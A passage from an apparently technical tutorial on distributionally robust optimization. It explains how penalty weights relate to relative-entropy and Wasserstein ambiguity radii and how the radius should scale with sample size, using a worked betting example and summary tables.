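3. Compute the worst-case probabilities qᵢ = exp(−δfᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(−δfⱼ).
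4. Compute their divergence from the nominal model, Σ qᵢ ln(nqᵢ). This is the implied radius.

The table below shows the results for the normal stake example, where the formulas are available. The last column is the chosen stake's lowest expected payoff under any model within the implied radius.

| δ | Stake | Implied ρ | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.833 | 0.0035 | 0.347 |
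| 0.1 | 0.714 | 0.0102 | 0.255 |
| 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.0313 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.0556 | 0.056 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.0800 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.1134 | 0.001 |

The radius ρ = 0.0192 falls between the rows for δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.25. Linear interpolation gives δ = 0.164, close to the exact 0.161. A user who needs more precision can bisect on δ, because the implied radius rises with δ.

Going from δ to ρ is easy because the worst-case model is a by-product of solving the penalised problem. In the other direction, the weight depends on the payoffs of the chosen decision, and the decision depends on the weight. The stake example happens to have a formula, δ = √(2ρ)/(2 − 4√(2ρ)), but most problems do not. Guan, Liang and Ma (2025), in *Robust Utility Maximization with Intractable Claims Under Distributional Ambiguity*, make this point for an investor who also holds a claim, such as an insurance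 liability, whose distribution is uncertain. Each penalty in their problem has an associated radius, but the penalty for a prescribed radius generally has no explicit expression. They trace the relation numerically instead, for a claim that pays 0 or 1. (For some regression problems with other ambiguity sets no conversion is necessary, because, as Blanchet and colleagues show, the radius is itself the penalty coefficient.)

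Financial risk managers use a similar calculation to assess how wrong a pricing model could be. *Non-Parametric Robust Model Risk Measurement with Path-Dependent Loss Functions* (2019) extends Glasserman and Xu's 2014 relative-entropy method to other divergences and to losses that depend on a whole price path. It computes both the worst-case risk and the divergence budget that the worst case uses. Reporting both is good practice for any robust decision because readers can then judge whether a model that far from the nominal one is believable.

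The match between the forms breaks down in some cases. *Measuring Model Risk* (2013) works through them for relative entropy and a fixed portfolio:

- If losses have a limit, as with a portfolio of bonds, the radius must stay below −ln p, where p is the nominal probability of the worst outcome. Beyond that, the set contains a model that puts all its probability on the worst outcome, and no finite weight matches. With ten observations and a single worst one, the limit is ln 10, or 2.3.
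- If the losses have a power tail, the constrained worst case is minus infinity at any positive radius, however small.
- Some tails lie between these extremes. There the weight can reach its threshold at a finite radius, and all larger radii share the threshold weight. No single model then attains the worst case, although models inside the set come arbitrarily close to it.

Ma and colleagues recommend Cressie-Read divergences for heavy-tailed payoffs for this reason.

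The conversion also fails, less obviously, when choices are indivisible. Suppose the bettor must stake either 0 or 1, with Y normal. At δ = 0.2 the penalised value of staking 1 is 0.5 − 2δ = 0.1, so the bettor stakes 1. The worst-case model has a divergence of 0.08, which the routine returns as the implied radius. But under the constrained objective with ρ = 0.08, staking 1 has a value of −0.3, so the bettor stakes nothing. The result here depends on whether the decision or the worst-case model is chosen first, so the condition for converting weights into radii fails.

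Hansen and colleagues warn that without this condition a penalised problem may have no constrained counterpart, although every solution to a constrained problem still solves some penalised problem. Guan and colleagues likewise find that without concave utility their results hold only for penalties that arise as multipliers for some radius. In the example, these penalties are the weights up to 0.125. When choices are indivisible, a user should therefore check an implied radius by solving the constrained problem at that radius.

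### Decisions over several periods

A radius needs more care than a weight when decisions are made in sequence. Suppose the bettor stakes on two independent days, and the ambiguity set limits the total relative entropy over both days to 0.0384. The best plan is to stake 0.608 each day. The matching weight δ is 0.161, and the worst-case model uses half of the allowed relative entropy on each day. A bettor who starts the second day with the full radius of 0.0384 again would stake only 0.446 instead of the planned 0.608. Keeping δ fixed at 0.161 leads the bettor to stake 0.608 on the second day without tracking how much of the radius is left.

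In the published version of *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2006) conclude that one-off and sequential versions of the robust problem give the same decision rules. In the constrained version, this requires keeping track of the unspent part of the budget, which they call continuation entropy. At each date, the worst-case model uses part of the remaining budget and divides the rest among the situations that could come next. In the two-day example, the bettor would start the second day with a remaining budget of 0.0192 and again stake 0.608. The multiplier stays constant throughout, but in richer problems the remaining budget varies with the state of the world.

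The 2004 version also explains why imposing the original constraint again at each date is not enough. The constraint weights future divergence by the probability of reaching it, so it places almost no limit on the worst-case model after a very unlikely event. A later decision maker facing the original set would also have to consider models that shift probability among events that have already happened or can no longer happen.

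Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed another remedy, enlarging the set of models until it amounts to a separate restriction at each date. Hansen and colleagues object that, for entropy constraints, the enlarged set hardly restricts the models at all. They show that limits on each period's divergence can reproduce the penalised decisions, but only if someone first solves the penalised problem to find the right limits and then commits to them. For repeated decisions, it is therefore simpler to choose a radius once, convert it to a weight and carry that forward than to carry the radius forward.

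## How the radius should shrink with sample size

The rule that converts a radius into a weight takes the radius as given, so the user still has to choose one. The standard argument has three steps:

1. The ambiguity set should contain the true distribution, because the worst-case payoff is then a lower bound on the true expected payoff of every decision.
2. No sample can guarantee this, so the set should contain the true distribution with probability 95%.
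3. The radius should therefore be the 95% quantile of the divergence between the data and the true distribution.

If the radius is chosen so that the ambiguity set contains the true distribution with 95% confidence, the sample size determines the caution and the user has nothing to tune. But the bound can hold even when the set does not contain the true distribution, and the decision problem gives no reason to choose 95%. Changing either the coverage requirement or the confidence level can change the radius more than tenfold.

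### Covering the whole distribution

Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2013), in *Robust solutions of optimization problems affected by uncertain probabilities*, treat the ambiguity set as a confidence set for a list of probabilities. Suppose Y can take k known values. Let p̂ᵢ be the share of the n observations with value i, and pᵢ its true probability. When the two lists are close, any smooth φ-divergence between them is approximately

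(φ″(1)/2) Σ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)²/p̂ᵢ.

The sum, multiplied by n, is a version of the statistic in Pearson's goodness-of-fit test. In large samples it follows a chi-square distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard normal variables. The number of squares in the sum, called the degrees of freedom, is k − 1 and not k, because the probabilities must add up to one. If χ²(k−1) denotes the 95% quantile, the radius is

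ρ = φ″(1) χ²(k−1)/(2n).

For relative entropy φ″(1) is 1, and the conversion rule gives the weight

δ ≈ √(χ²(k−1)/(n Var f)).

The weight falls as 1/√n, so quadrupling the data halves it if the payoff's variance stays the same. The constrained objective is approximately the average payoff minus √χ²(k−1) standard errors, where the standard error is the payoff's standard deviation divided by √n. This holds for every smooth divergence because φ″(1) cancels.

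The table shows the radius at n = 100 under relative entropy. The stakes come from the normal formula 1 − 2√(2ρ), for data with an assumed mean of 1 and standard deviation of 2.

| Possible values of Y | χ²(k−1) | Radius | Standard errors deducted | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.84 | 0.019 | 1.96 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 9.49 | 0.047 | 3.08 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 16.9 | 0.085 | 4.11 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 30.1 | 0.151 | 5.49 | 0 |
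| 50 | 66.3 | 0.332 | 8.14 | 0 |

The stake depends heavily on k, the number of bands into which returns are rounded, and k often depends on how the returns were recorded. Rounding the same returns into twenty bands instead of five reduces the stake from 0.38 to zero. With twenty bands there are many more probabilities to estimate, but the evidence about the mean return, which is all that matters for the bet, is practically the same.

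The formula also holds only in the limit as n grows with k fixed, so it is unreliable when k is as large as n. Suppose 50 observations come from 50 equally likely values. On average about 18 of the values never appear, and the chance that all 50 appear is about 3 in 10²¹. If even one is missing, the relative entropy D(Q|P) of the true distribution Q from the data P is infinite, so no finite radius is large enough. The reverse divergence, D(P|Q), averages the log-ratio over the data, so it stays finite. Its mean here is about 0.57, but the chi-square approximation gives 0.49.

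If a user with continuous data treats every observation as its own outcome, then k = n, and the number of probabilities to estimate grows as fast as the data. The radius therefore falls only from 0.66 at n = 50 to 0.54 at n = 1,000, and the user would never become much less cautious as the sample grew.

### Covering only the expected payoff

If the ambiguity set contains the true distribution, its worst-case expected payoff is a valid lower bound on the true expected payoff. The bound also holds when the set excludes the true distribution, as long as some model in the set has an expected payoff no higher than the true one, even if that model is very different from the true distribution.

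Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, showed how much difference this makes. He simulated a newsvendor who orders 30 units before learning demand, which averages about 20. In each of 1,000 runs, he drew 30 observations of demand, computed the lowest and highest expected loss within the ambiguity set, and checked whether the true expected loss lay between them. With the radius based on χ²(k−1), it did so in 99.6% of runs when demand could take five values and in 100% when it could take ten or more, compared with a target of 95%.

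He explains that the degrees of freedom should count the quantities being estimated. Bounding the expected payoff of one decision requires estimating only one number, so he replaced the χ²(k−1) quantile with the χ²(1) quantile, which is 3.84 for every k. Coverage of the expected loss was then between 94% and 96%.

The small-radius rule leads to the same result. By that rule, a set of radius ρ contains models under which a fixed decision's expected payoff is as much as √(2ρ)·s below the sample average, where s is the payoff's standard deviation on the data. In large samples the true expected payoff lies within 1.96·s/√n of the sample average 95% of the time. The two distances are equal when

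ρ = 1.96²/(2n) = 3.84/(2n).

The worst-case payoff is then the lower end of the ordinary 95% confidence interval for a mean. The formal result rests on Owen's 1988 theorem on empirical likelihood, a method based on the most likely reweighting of the data that has a given mean.

At k = n = 50, the radius from χ²(k−1) is 0.66 and the radius from χ²(1) is 0.038, about seventeen times smaller. For a payoff of given variance, the larger radius gives a penalty weight about four times that of the smaller one. This comparison is rough because the formula for the larger radius fails at that sample size, but the gap is also wide at sample sizes where the formula is reliable. With two outcomes, the radii are equal because there is only one probability to estimate.

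The smaller set is a poor confidence set for the distribution itself. In large samples it contains the true distribution about 57% of the time when there are five outcomes and about 5% when there are eleven. If Y is continuous, the set never contains the true distribution, because every distribution in it puts all its probability on the sampled values. The bound on the payoff still works, however. With continuous demand, Lam found that it held 92% of the time at n = 20 and 94.5% at n = 50.

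Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, prove a similar result for the value of the best decision under any smooth divergence. If that decision is unique, the true optimal value lies between the robust bounds with a probability that approaches 95% as n grows. Their radius is χ²(1)/n because they scale each generator so that φ″(1) = 2. For ordinary relative entropy, the equivalent radius is half as large.

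Someone who wants only a lower bound on the payoff can use a smaller set. Duchi and colleagues show that the 90% quantile of the same distribution, 2.71, gives a one-sided bound that holds 95% of the time, because the bound fails only if the true payoff is below it. The radius is then 1.35/n instead of 1.92/n.

### Where the guarantee weakens

Lam's derivation for one degree of freedom assumes the decision is chosen before seeing the data, so it does not account for the optimizer's curse. Lam therefore tested whether the bounds held for twenty order quantities at once. With the radius from χ²(1), they held for all twenty in only 82% to 87% of runs. With five demand levels and the radius from χ²(k−1), they did in 98% to 99% of runs.

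His correction replaces χ²(1) with a larger quantile q, which allows for the largest error across all the decisions. For a single decision variable, q approximately solves

Pr(χ² variable with one degree of freedom ≥ q) + (L/π) e^(−q/2) = 0.05.

L measures how much the pattern of payoffs changes as the decision moves across its range. It is an angle in radians, and the cosine of the angle between two decisions is the correlation of their payoffs. In the stake example L is zero because the payoffs of all positive stakes are perfectly correlated, so a sample that overstates the expected payoff of one stake overstates it for all of them. If the correlation falls steadily to 0.54 between the two ends of the range, L is 1 and q is 5.05, which makes the radius about 30% larger. With this correction, the bounds in Lam's simulations held for all twenty quantities in 93% to 96% of runs.

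The correction matters most when the user must satisfy a constraint, or when several quite different decisions are almost equally good. If one decision is clearly best, the chosen decision approaches it as data accumulate, and neighbouring decisions have nearly the same sampling error. This is why Duchi and colleagues can keep one degree of freedom.

Their guarantee applies to large samples, and their simulations suggest that the required sample size can be very large. They computed nominal 95% intervals for the optimal value in 1,250 simulated samples of each size. The table gives the percentage that contained the true value.

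| Observations | Portfolio of 20 assets | Newsvendor with several products | Tail-risk problem with heavy-tailed losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75 | 30 | 29 |
| 100 | 91 | 78 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 93 | 53 |
| 10,000 | 96 | 95 | 67 |
| 100,000 | – | – | 94 |

Ordinary normal confidence intervals did much better in small samples, with 91% coverage for the newsvendor at n = 20. A likely reason, at least for the heavy-tailed losses, is that a set built by reweighting the sample cannot include a loss worse than any observed. Increasing the radius stops helping once all the probability is on the worst observation.

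Dependence between observations also reduces coverage. Duchi and colleagues show that, for data whose dependence fades over time, the right radius is larger by the ratio of the payoff's long-run variance, which includes correlations between payoffs at different dates, to its ordinary variance. Suppose each day's payoff has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous day's, and the correlation halves with every further day. The ratio is then 3, so a hundred days are equivalent to about 33 independent observations. Ignoring this and setting ρ = 1.92/n gives an interval that holds about 74% of the time. In practice, the ratio is rarely known and has to be estimated from the same data.

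### What 95% costs

The table applies ρ = 1.92/n to the stake example with normal Y, again for data with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. It lists the true expected payoff, which would be 0.5 for a stake of 1.

| Observations | Radius | Stake | Matching δ | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.128 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 25 | 0.077 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.0192 | 0.61 | 0.161 | 0.42 |
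| 400 | 0.0048 | 0.80 | 0.061 | 0.48 |
| 1,600 | 0.0012 | 0.90 | 0.027 | 0.495 |

With 15 observations or fewer, the radius exceeds 0.125 and the bettor stakes nothing. In general, the bettor stakes the sample mean minus 3.92/√n, or nothing if this is negative. Since the standard error of the mean is 2/√n, the bettor bets only when the mean return is significantly above zero in the usual two-sided test at the 5% level. This condition is strict for a betting decision because, unlike a scientist who withholds a claim until there is more evidence, a bettor who waits loses the payoff in the meantime.

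Because the stake rises as the radius shrinks, the weight falls much faster than 1/√n when n is small. Between 25 and 100 observations it falls by a factor of 5.6, while 1/√n falls by a factor of 2. By 1,600 observations the 1/√n rule is nearly right.

The bettor deducts z standard errors, where z is 1.96 for the two-sided bound and 1.645 for the one-sided bound. Sampling error alone lowers the average payoff by 2/n, as with the sample-average solution. The deduction lowers it by a further 2z²/n, provided the stake is almost always positive. At n = 100, sampling error lowers the average payoff by 0.02, and the deduction lowers it by a further 0.054 with the one-sided bound or 0.077 with the two-sided bound. In this example, a bettor who wanted the highest average payoff would set z to zero.

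The smaller robust stake gives the bettor a better guarantee. At n = 100, the one-sided 95% lower bound on expected payoff is 0.171 for a stake of 1 and 0.225 for the robust stake of 0.67. The guarantee rises by 0.054, and the true expected payoff falls by exactly the same amount. A bettor who only needs an honest forecast for the accounts does better to stake 1 and report the lower bound of 0.171, which avoids the loss in expected payoff.

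The 95% level is a convention from statistical testing and does not follow from the decision problem. At n = 100, a one-sided level of 75% gives a stake of 0.87 and a cost in expected payoff of 0.009, while a level of 99% gives a stake of 0.53 and a cost of 0.108. A later section examines how 95% sets perform on portfolio data.

### Demanding that disappointment become rarer

At a fixed 95% level, the estimate is too high 5% of the time however much data there is. Someone who makes many decisions as data accumulate may want that chance to shrink. Bennouna and Van Parys (2021), in *Learning and Decision-Making with Data*, cap the chance that the true expected payoff falls short of its estimate at e^(−aₙ), and ask how the best method depends on how fast aₙ grows. The cap applies to leading order in large samples, and they assume a finite list of possible outcomes.

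They call a method best if it satisfies the demand and, for every decision and every distribution, deducts no more from the average payoff on the data than any other method that satisfies it. Such a method need not exist, since one method might deduct less for some distributions and more for others. They prove that it does exist at every speed, and that its form changes abruptly at exponential speed. The table translates their results from costs to payoffs.

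| Speed of aₙ | Best objective | Ambiguity set | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than n | Lowest possible payoff | Every distribution over the possible outcomes | Unlimited |
| Proportional to n, aₙ ≈ rn | Worst expected payoff in the set | Models Q with D(P\|Q) ≤ r | Constant, r |
| Slower than n, but growing without limit | Average payoff minus √(2aₙ/n) standard deviations | Models Q with Σ(qᵢ − pᵢ)²/(2pᵢ) ≤ aₙ/n | aₙ/n, shrinking to zero |

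The relative entropy in the middle row runs from the data P to the model Q, the reverse of the direction in the earlier sections. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved in *From Data to Decisions* that this constant radius is best among methods that do not use the sample size directly. Bennouna and Van Parys later showed that even a method with access to n cannot do better and converge to the truth.

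Large deviations theory explains both the direction of the divergence and the constant radius. If the true distribution is Q, the chance that n observations have frequencies close to P is approximately e^(−nD(P|Q)). Suppose the data look like P and the estimate ignores some model Q whose expected payoff is lower than the estimate and whose D(P|Q) is below r. If Q is the truth, data like P occur with a probability that exceeds e^(−rn), and the estimate is too high whenever they do. This violates the demand that the probability of an overestimate be at most about e^(−rn), so the set must include every such Q. A model with D(P|Q) above r produces such data too rarely to matter. The radius stays fixed because the sample size multiplies both exponents and cancels.

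If the chance of error is required to fall more slowly, the same comparison gives a radius of aₙ/n. The sets are then small enough that both directions of relative entropy are close to the chi-square distance in the last row. Lam's and Duchi's sets have a fixed chance of error, so aₙ stays constant and their radius shrinks as 1/n.

At a constant radius the direction matters. Suppose Y can be 3 or −1, and every observation so far is 3. A set based on D(Q|P) contains only the data, because any model that allows −1 is infinitely far away. A set based on D(P|Q) ≤ 0.05 allows −1 a probability of up to 4.9%. The user must of course know that −1 is possible. The worst expected payoff in such a set has a formula with a single unknown number β:

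max over β ≤ lowest possible payoff of { β + e^(−r) exp(E_P[ln(f − β)]) }.

The exponential term is the geometric mean of the amounts by which the payoff exceeds β. If payoffs have no lower limit, no β qualifies and the worst case is minus infinity, because a model can put a tiny probability on an enormous loss and still stay close to the data in this direction. A bettor facing normally distributed returns would therefore refuse every bet, whatever the value of r.

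When Y is 3 or −1 and each occurs in half the data, the formula gives a stake of 1 − 2√(1 − e^(−2r)). At r = 0.05 the stake is 0.38, even after a million observations. If r is 0.144 or more, the bettor never stakes anything.

The demand causes these strange results for a bettor with plenty of trustworthy data. At r = 0.05 and n = 1,000, it limits the chance of disappointment to roughly 2 in 10²², which few decisions need. If the bettor instead lets the chance fall as 1/n², then aₙ = 2 ln n and the radius is 2(ln n)/n, which shrinks to zero. Over an endless series of decisions, one for each new observation, the expected number of disappointments is then only 1.6, so even an indefinite series of decisions does not require a constant radius.

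A constant radius makes more sense for misspecification, since more data does not remove it. But the proofs assume independent observations from the distribution that will produce the payoff, so they do not show how large the radius should be under misspecification. A user who worries about both sampling error and misspecification could let the radius fall towards a floor based on how wrong the model might be.

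The word "best" should also be read with caution because Bennouna and Van Parys compare methods by how close the estimated payoff is to the true one, not by the average payoff that the decisions earn. They cite a 2021 proof by Lam that, under mild conditions, the sample-average solution has the smallest average shortfall from the best possible payoff in large samples. The variance penalty is therefore the best way, by their measure, to meet a requirement about disappointment, but a user who has no such requirement has no reason to use it.

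The results also determine only the leading term in the chance of disappointment. For aₙ = ln n, the chance should fall as 1/n. At n = 100, 1/n is 1% and the radius is 0.046, but the normal approximation gives a 1% chance with a radius of only 0.027. However, Bennouna and Van Parys can guarantee a bound at every sample size only by subtracting a further (7K/3)(aₙ/n) from the estimate, where K is twice the largest absolute payoff. In the two-outcome example with stakes up to 1, K is 5. The extra deduction at n = 100 is 0.54, almost as much as the 0.61 that the variance penalty subtracts at a stake of 1. Such guarantees are often too loose to be useful for samples of a few hundred.

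### The cost of each demand at n = 100

The last table compares the requirements for a Y with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, assuming the data match the true distribution. The row for an exponentially falling chance uses the two-outcome formula, and the other rows use the average payoff minus √(2ρ) standard deviations. The final column shows which requirements become less strict as data accumulate.

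| Demand | Radius | Stake | Expected payoff | Stake at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (sample-average solution) | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Floor on the payoff holds 95% of the time | 0.0135 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Two-sided interval for the payoff holds 95% of the time | 0.0192 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Set contains the true distribution 95% of the time, 5 outcomes | 0.047 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
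| The same, 20 outcomes | 0.151 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Chance of disappointment falls as 1/n | 0.046 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| Chance falls as e^(−0.05n) | 0.050 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Chance falls faster than exponentially | Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A bettor gives up about a tenth of the attainable payoff to get a one-sided floor, and almost two fifths to ensure that the ambiguity set contains a five-outcome distribution. At a hundred observations, the requirements with radii near 0.05 reduce the payoff by nearly the same amount, although they have quite different purposes. By ten thousand observations, a bettor who asks for a failure probability of 1/n gives up less than 1% of the attainable payoff, while one who asks for e^(−0.05n) still gives up 38%.

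## Penalties based on transport distance

A relative-entropy set around the data can reweight the observed outcomes but cannot add new ones. Transport distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another, so a model with new outcomes can still be close to the data. The penalty on this distance limits how sharply the payoff responds to a shift in the outcome, whereas the penalty in the earlier sections limits the payoff's variance.

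### The least average distance

A transport plan turns one distribution into another by specifying how much of each outcome's probability moves and where it goes. The transport distance, or Wasserstein distance, between the two distributions is the smallest average distance moved under any such plan. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, used this distance to define ambiguity sets because such a set around a finite sample contains continuous distributions as well as discrete ones.

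Let Y be 3 or −1 with equal probability. Lowering the probability of 3 to 0.4 moves 0.1 of the probability a distance of 4, so the transport distance is 0.4. Lowering both outcomes by 0.4, to 2.6 and −1.4, also gives a distance of 0.4. The relative entropy is 0.020 for the first change and infinite for the second.

These distances average how far the probability moves. Another version averages the squared distances and takes the square root, which gives 1.26 for the first change and still 0.4 for the second. Squaring therefore penalizes moving a little probability a long way much more than moving all of it a little.

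### Squared cost penalises the slope of the payoff

Let λ be the price per unit of average squared distance. It takes the place of 1/δ, so a lower price means more caution. Each observation can move independently of the others, so the inner problem splits into one small problem per observation. An observation y moves to the value z that minimises

f(x,z) + λ(z − y)².

In the stake example f(x,z) is xz − x²/2, and the derivative x + 2λ(z − y) is zero at z = y − x/(2λ). Every observation therefore moves down by x/(2λ). This lowers the payoff by x²/(2λ), the penalty adds back x²/(4λ), and the objective is

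E_P[f] − x²/(4λ).

With a mean return of 1, the best stake is 2λ/(1 + 2λ), which is 0.67 at λ = 1 and 0.5 at λ = 0.5. Because all observations move the same distance, a stake of x implies a radius r of x/(2λ).

To convert a radius r to a penalty weight λ, the bettor maximises the penalised value minus λr² over λ, as in the earlier conversion for relative entropy. For a positive stake x, the maximising λ is x/(2r) and the constrained objective is E_P[f] − rx, which is largest at x = 1 − r. At r = 0.392, the stake is 0.608 and λ is 0.776. The penalised value is 0.304, and subtracting λr² = 0.119 gives the guaranteed payoff of 0.185.

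For normal Y, relative entropy gave the same stake and values with ρ = 0.0192 and δ = 0.161. Both worst cases are the same normal distribution, with its mean lowered by 0.392. But if the standard deviation of Y rises from 2 to 4, the bettor who uses relative entropy cuts the stake to 0.216 with ρ fixed, or to 0.279 with δ fixed. The bettor who uses transport distance still stakes 0.608 in either form, because the penalty depends on the slope of the payoff, x, and not on the spread of Y.

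A penalty that does not grow with the standard deviation is a poor response to sampling error, since doubling the standard deviation also doubles the standard error of the mean. It makes more sense as a response to misspecification. If an instrument may read 0.392 too high, that error does not grow when the quantity it measures becomes more variable.

The difference also affects how a bettor divides money between assets. Suppose two independent returns both have mean 1, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.2, and the cost of staking is half the sum of the squared stakes. With ρ = 0.0192, the robust stakes are 0.61 and 0.99. With a transport radius of 0.392, measured as straight-line distance, both stakes are 0.72, although the second return is much more predictable. Measuring each return's movement in units of its own standard deviation would again make the stake on the first return smaller.

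*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) shows that for nonlinear payoffs under squared cost, the constrained objective deducts approximately r times the root-mean-square slope of the payoff across the data. The error is at most hr², where h bounds how fast the slope changes.

The radius r has the units of Y, unlike a relative-entropy radius. If the bettor restates returns in per cent, r must be multiplied by 100 to describe the same set.

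### Plain cost has a threshold

If the penalty is λ per unit of plain distance, lowering an observation by one unit adds λ to the objective and reduces the payoff by the stake x. If λ is above x, no observation moves and the objective is the ordinary average payoff. If λ is below x, every further unit of movement lowers the total, so the worst case is minus infinity, unless Y has a lowest possible value, in which case all observations move there. Total variation has a similar threshold, though its worst case cannot include new outcomes.

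A bettor who fixes a penalty weight λ below 1 therefore stakes exactly λ, because smaller stakes carry no penalty and larger ones have an unbounded loss. The weight no longer determines the radius, because at a stake of x = λ every downward shift adds exactly as much penalty as it takes from the payoff, so many different models tie for worst.

The constrained form is better behaved. Gao shows that it deducts at most r times the steepest slope of the payoff. The deduction equals this bound if outcomes are unbounded and the steepest slope persists at extreme values. In the stake example the deduction is rx, as under squared cost, and the stake is again 1 − r.

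In some problems the radius r has no effect on the decision. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) considers a newsvendor who loses 1 for each unsold unit and 4 for each unit of unmet demand. The steepest slope of the loss is 4 whatever the newsvendor orders, so the robust objective deducts 4r from the expected payoff of every order quantity and the best order stays the same. This assumes that the ambiguity set places no limits on demand.

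A transport cost proportional to distance does not work for payoffs that fall faster than linearly. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example in which Y is always 0 and the loss is Y². A model that puts probability r/z on the value z and the rest on 0 is at distance r from the truth, and its expected loss is rz. Since z can be arbitrarily large, the worst-case expected loss is infinite at every positive radius r.

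### Fixing the price and computing the radius afterwards

Suppose the decision is a forecast x of Y, and the payoff is −(Y − x)². With a squared transport cost, the worst-case penalized loss is finite when the penalty weight λ is above 1 and infinite otherwise. When λ is above 1, the worst case moves each observation away from the forecast by its own error divided by λ − 1. At λ = 3 every error grows by half, which raises the expected squared loss to 2.25 times the ordinary loss. Subtracting the penalty, which is 0.75 times the ordinary loss, leaves a penalized loss of 1.5 times the ordinary loss.

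Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi's *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) presented an early method for training machine-learning models to withstand small changes in their inputs. The method fixes the penalty weight instead of the radius. If the loss is smooth and the weight is large enough, the worst-case change to each data point is unique and easy to find. The method then computes the level of robustness from the average transport cost of these changes.

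In the forecasting example at λ = 3, errors with a root mean square of 2 imply a radius of 1. In the stake example, the same calculation gives a radius of x/(2λ). The penalty weight λ is convenient for computation but gives little information about how much data supports the decision, so the user still needs a reason to think the resulting radius is suitable.

### How the transport radius depends on sample size

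Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn first chose the radius so that the set contains the true distribution with a given probability. For distributions with light tails, their radius shrinks as n^(−1/2) when the outcome has one dimension, and as n^(−1/d) when it has d dimensions and d is above 2. It shrinks more slowly in higher dimensions because a sample of the same size leaves larger gaps. For example, filling a ten-dimensional unit cube with 1,000 equal smaller cubes, one around each observation, would take cubes with sides of about 0.5.

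The tutorial *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) describes this rate as essentially the best possible for covering the whole distribution, but adds that a smaller radius can still give a valid bound on the payoff, as with divergence sets. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn had already warned that their radius is too cautious in practice, partly because its constants are loose and it does not use the observed data.

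Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, choose the smallest radius at which, with 95% probability, the set contains at least one model whose best decision is also the best decision under the true distribution. This is a weaker requirement than containing the true distribution itself, which may be quite different from that model.

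In the stake example the best stake equals the mean of Y, so a stake of 1 is best under any model with mean 1. If the data have mean m, the cheapest way to produce such a model is to move every observation by 1 − m, which gives a transport distance of |1 − m|. The standard error of m is 2/√n, so the 95% radius is

r = 1.96 × 2/√n,

or 0.392 at n = 100. The robust stake, m − r, is the lower end of the ordinary 95% confidence interval for the mean. (Blanchet, Kang and Murthy state the radius as a transport cost, which under squared cost is 0.392², or 0.154.)

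The table extends the example to d independent returns, each with a standard deviation of 2 and its own stake. The first two columns of figures are for n = 100 and use straight-line distance. Both radii halve when the sample size quadruples, so the last column shows how much more demanding it is to cover the whole distribution.

| Number of returns d | Radius that bounds the payoff of one fixed set of stakes | Radius that covers the best stakes | Factor of extra data that halves the radius covering the distribution |
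|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 32 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 0.39 | 1.12 | about 1 million |

The radius that covers the best stakes grows with d because there are more means to estimate, but only slowly. It can grow even more slowly in regression with many predictors. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy derive a radius for the square-root lasso, a regression method that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. At 95% confidence, their radius only doubles when the number of predictors rises from one to a thousand.

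Most of their results describe the limit as n grows with the number of dimensions fixed. Gao points out that this leaves open what happens at realistic sample sizes, and proves a bound that holds at finite n. With a radius of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, the robust value bounds the true expected loss of every decision at once, apart from a remainder of order 1/n. The bound requires conditions on the true distribution that a user cannot fully check from the data.

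Transport distance still has one practical disadvantage compared with relative entropy, which is that its radius contains the standard deviation of Y, and the user has to estimate it. The relative-entropy radius of 1.92/n is the same for every problem, because the divergence already allows for the spread of the payoff. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy acknowledge this advantage of likelihood-based methods, although the standard deviation is often easy to estimate.

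The matching penalty weight λ rises roughly as √n, where n is the sample size. In the stake example with squared transport distance, λ is 0.776 at n = 100, 2.05 at n = 400 and 12.3 at n = 10,000.

### Rare events and uneven use of the budget

When transport cost equals distance, a radius of 0.392 allows every observation to shift by 0.392, or 9.8% of the probability to move by 4. Moving probability that far can make a rare event look common. *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (Shen, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planner who adds generating capacity before knowing electricity demand. Demand is 1, 1.5, 2 or 4, with probabilities 0.35, 0.34, 0.30 and 0.01, and the radius is 0.15. The distance from 2 to 4 is 2, so the radius allows a probability of 0.075 to move between them. This raises the probability of the extreme demand from 1% to 8.5%, and the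 planner adds 1.5 units of capacity instead of 0.5.

Transport distance permits this because it limits how far probability moves but does not directly limit the ratio of new to old probabilities. Shen and colleagues add a relative-entropy term to the distance, which reduces the worst-case probability of the extreme demand to 4.8% in the example. However, this makes any model with an unobserved outcome infinitely far away again, so the set loses the main advantage of transport distance. That may be a reasonable trade-off if the extreme event is in the data only because somebody added it.

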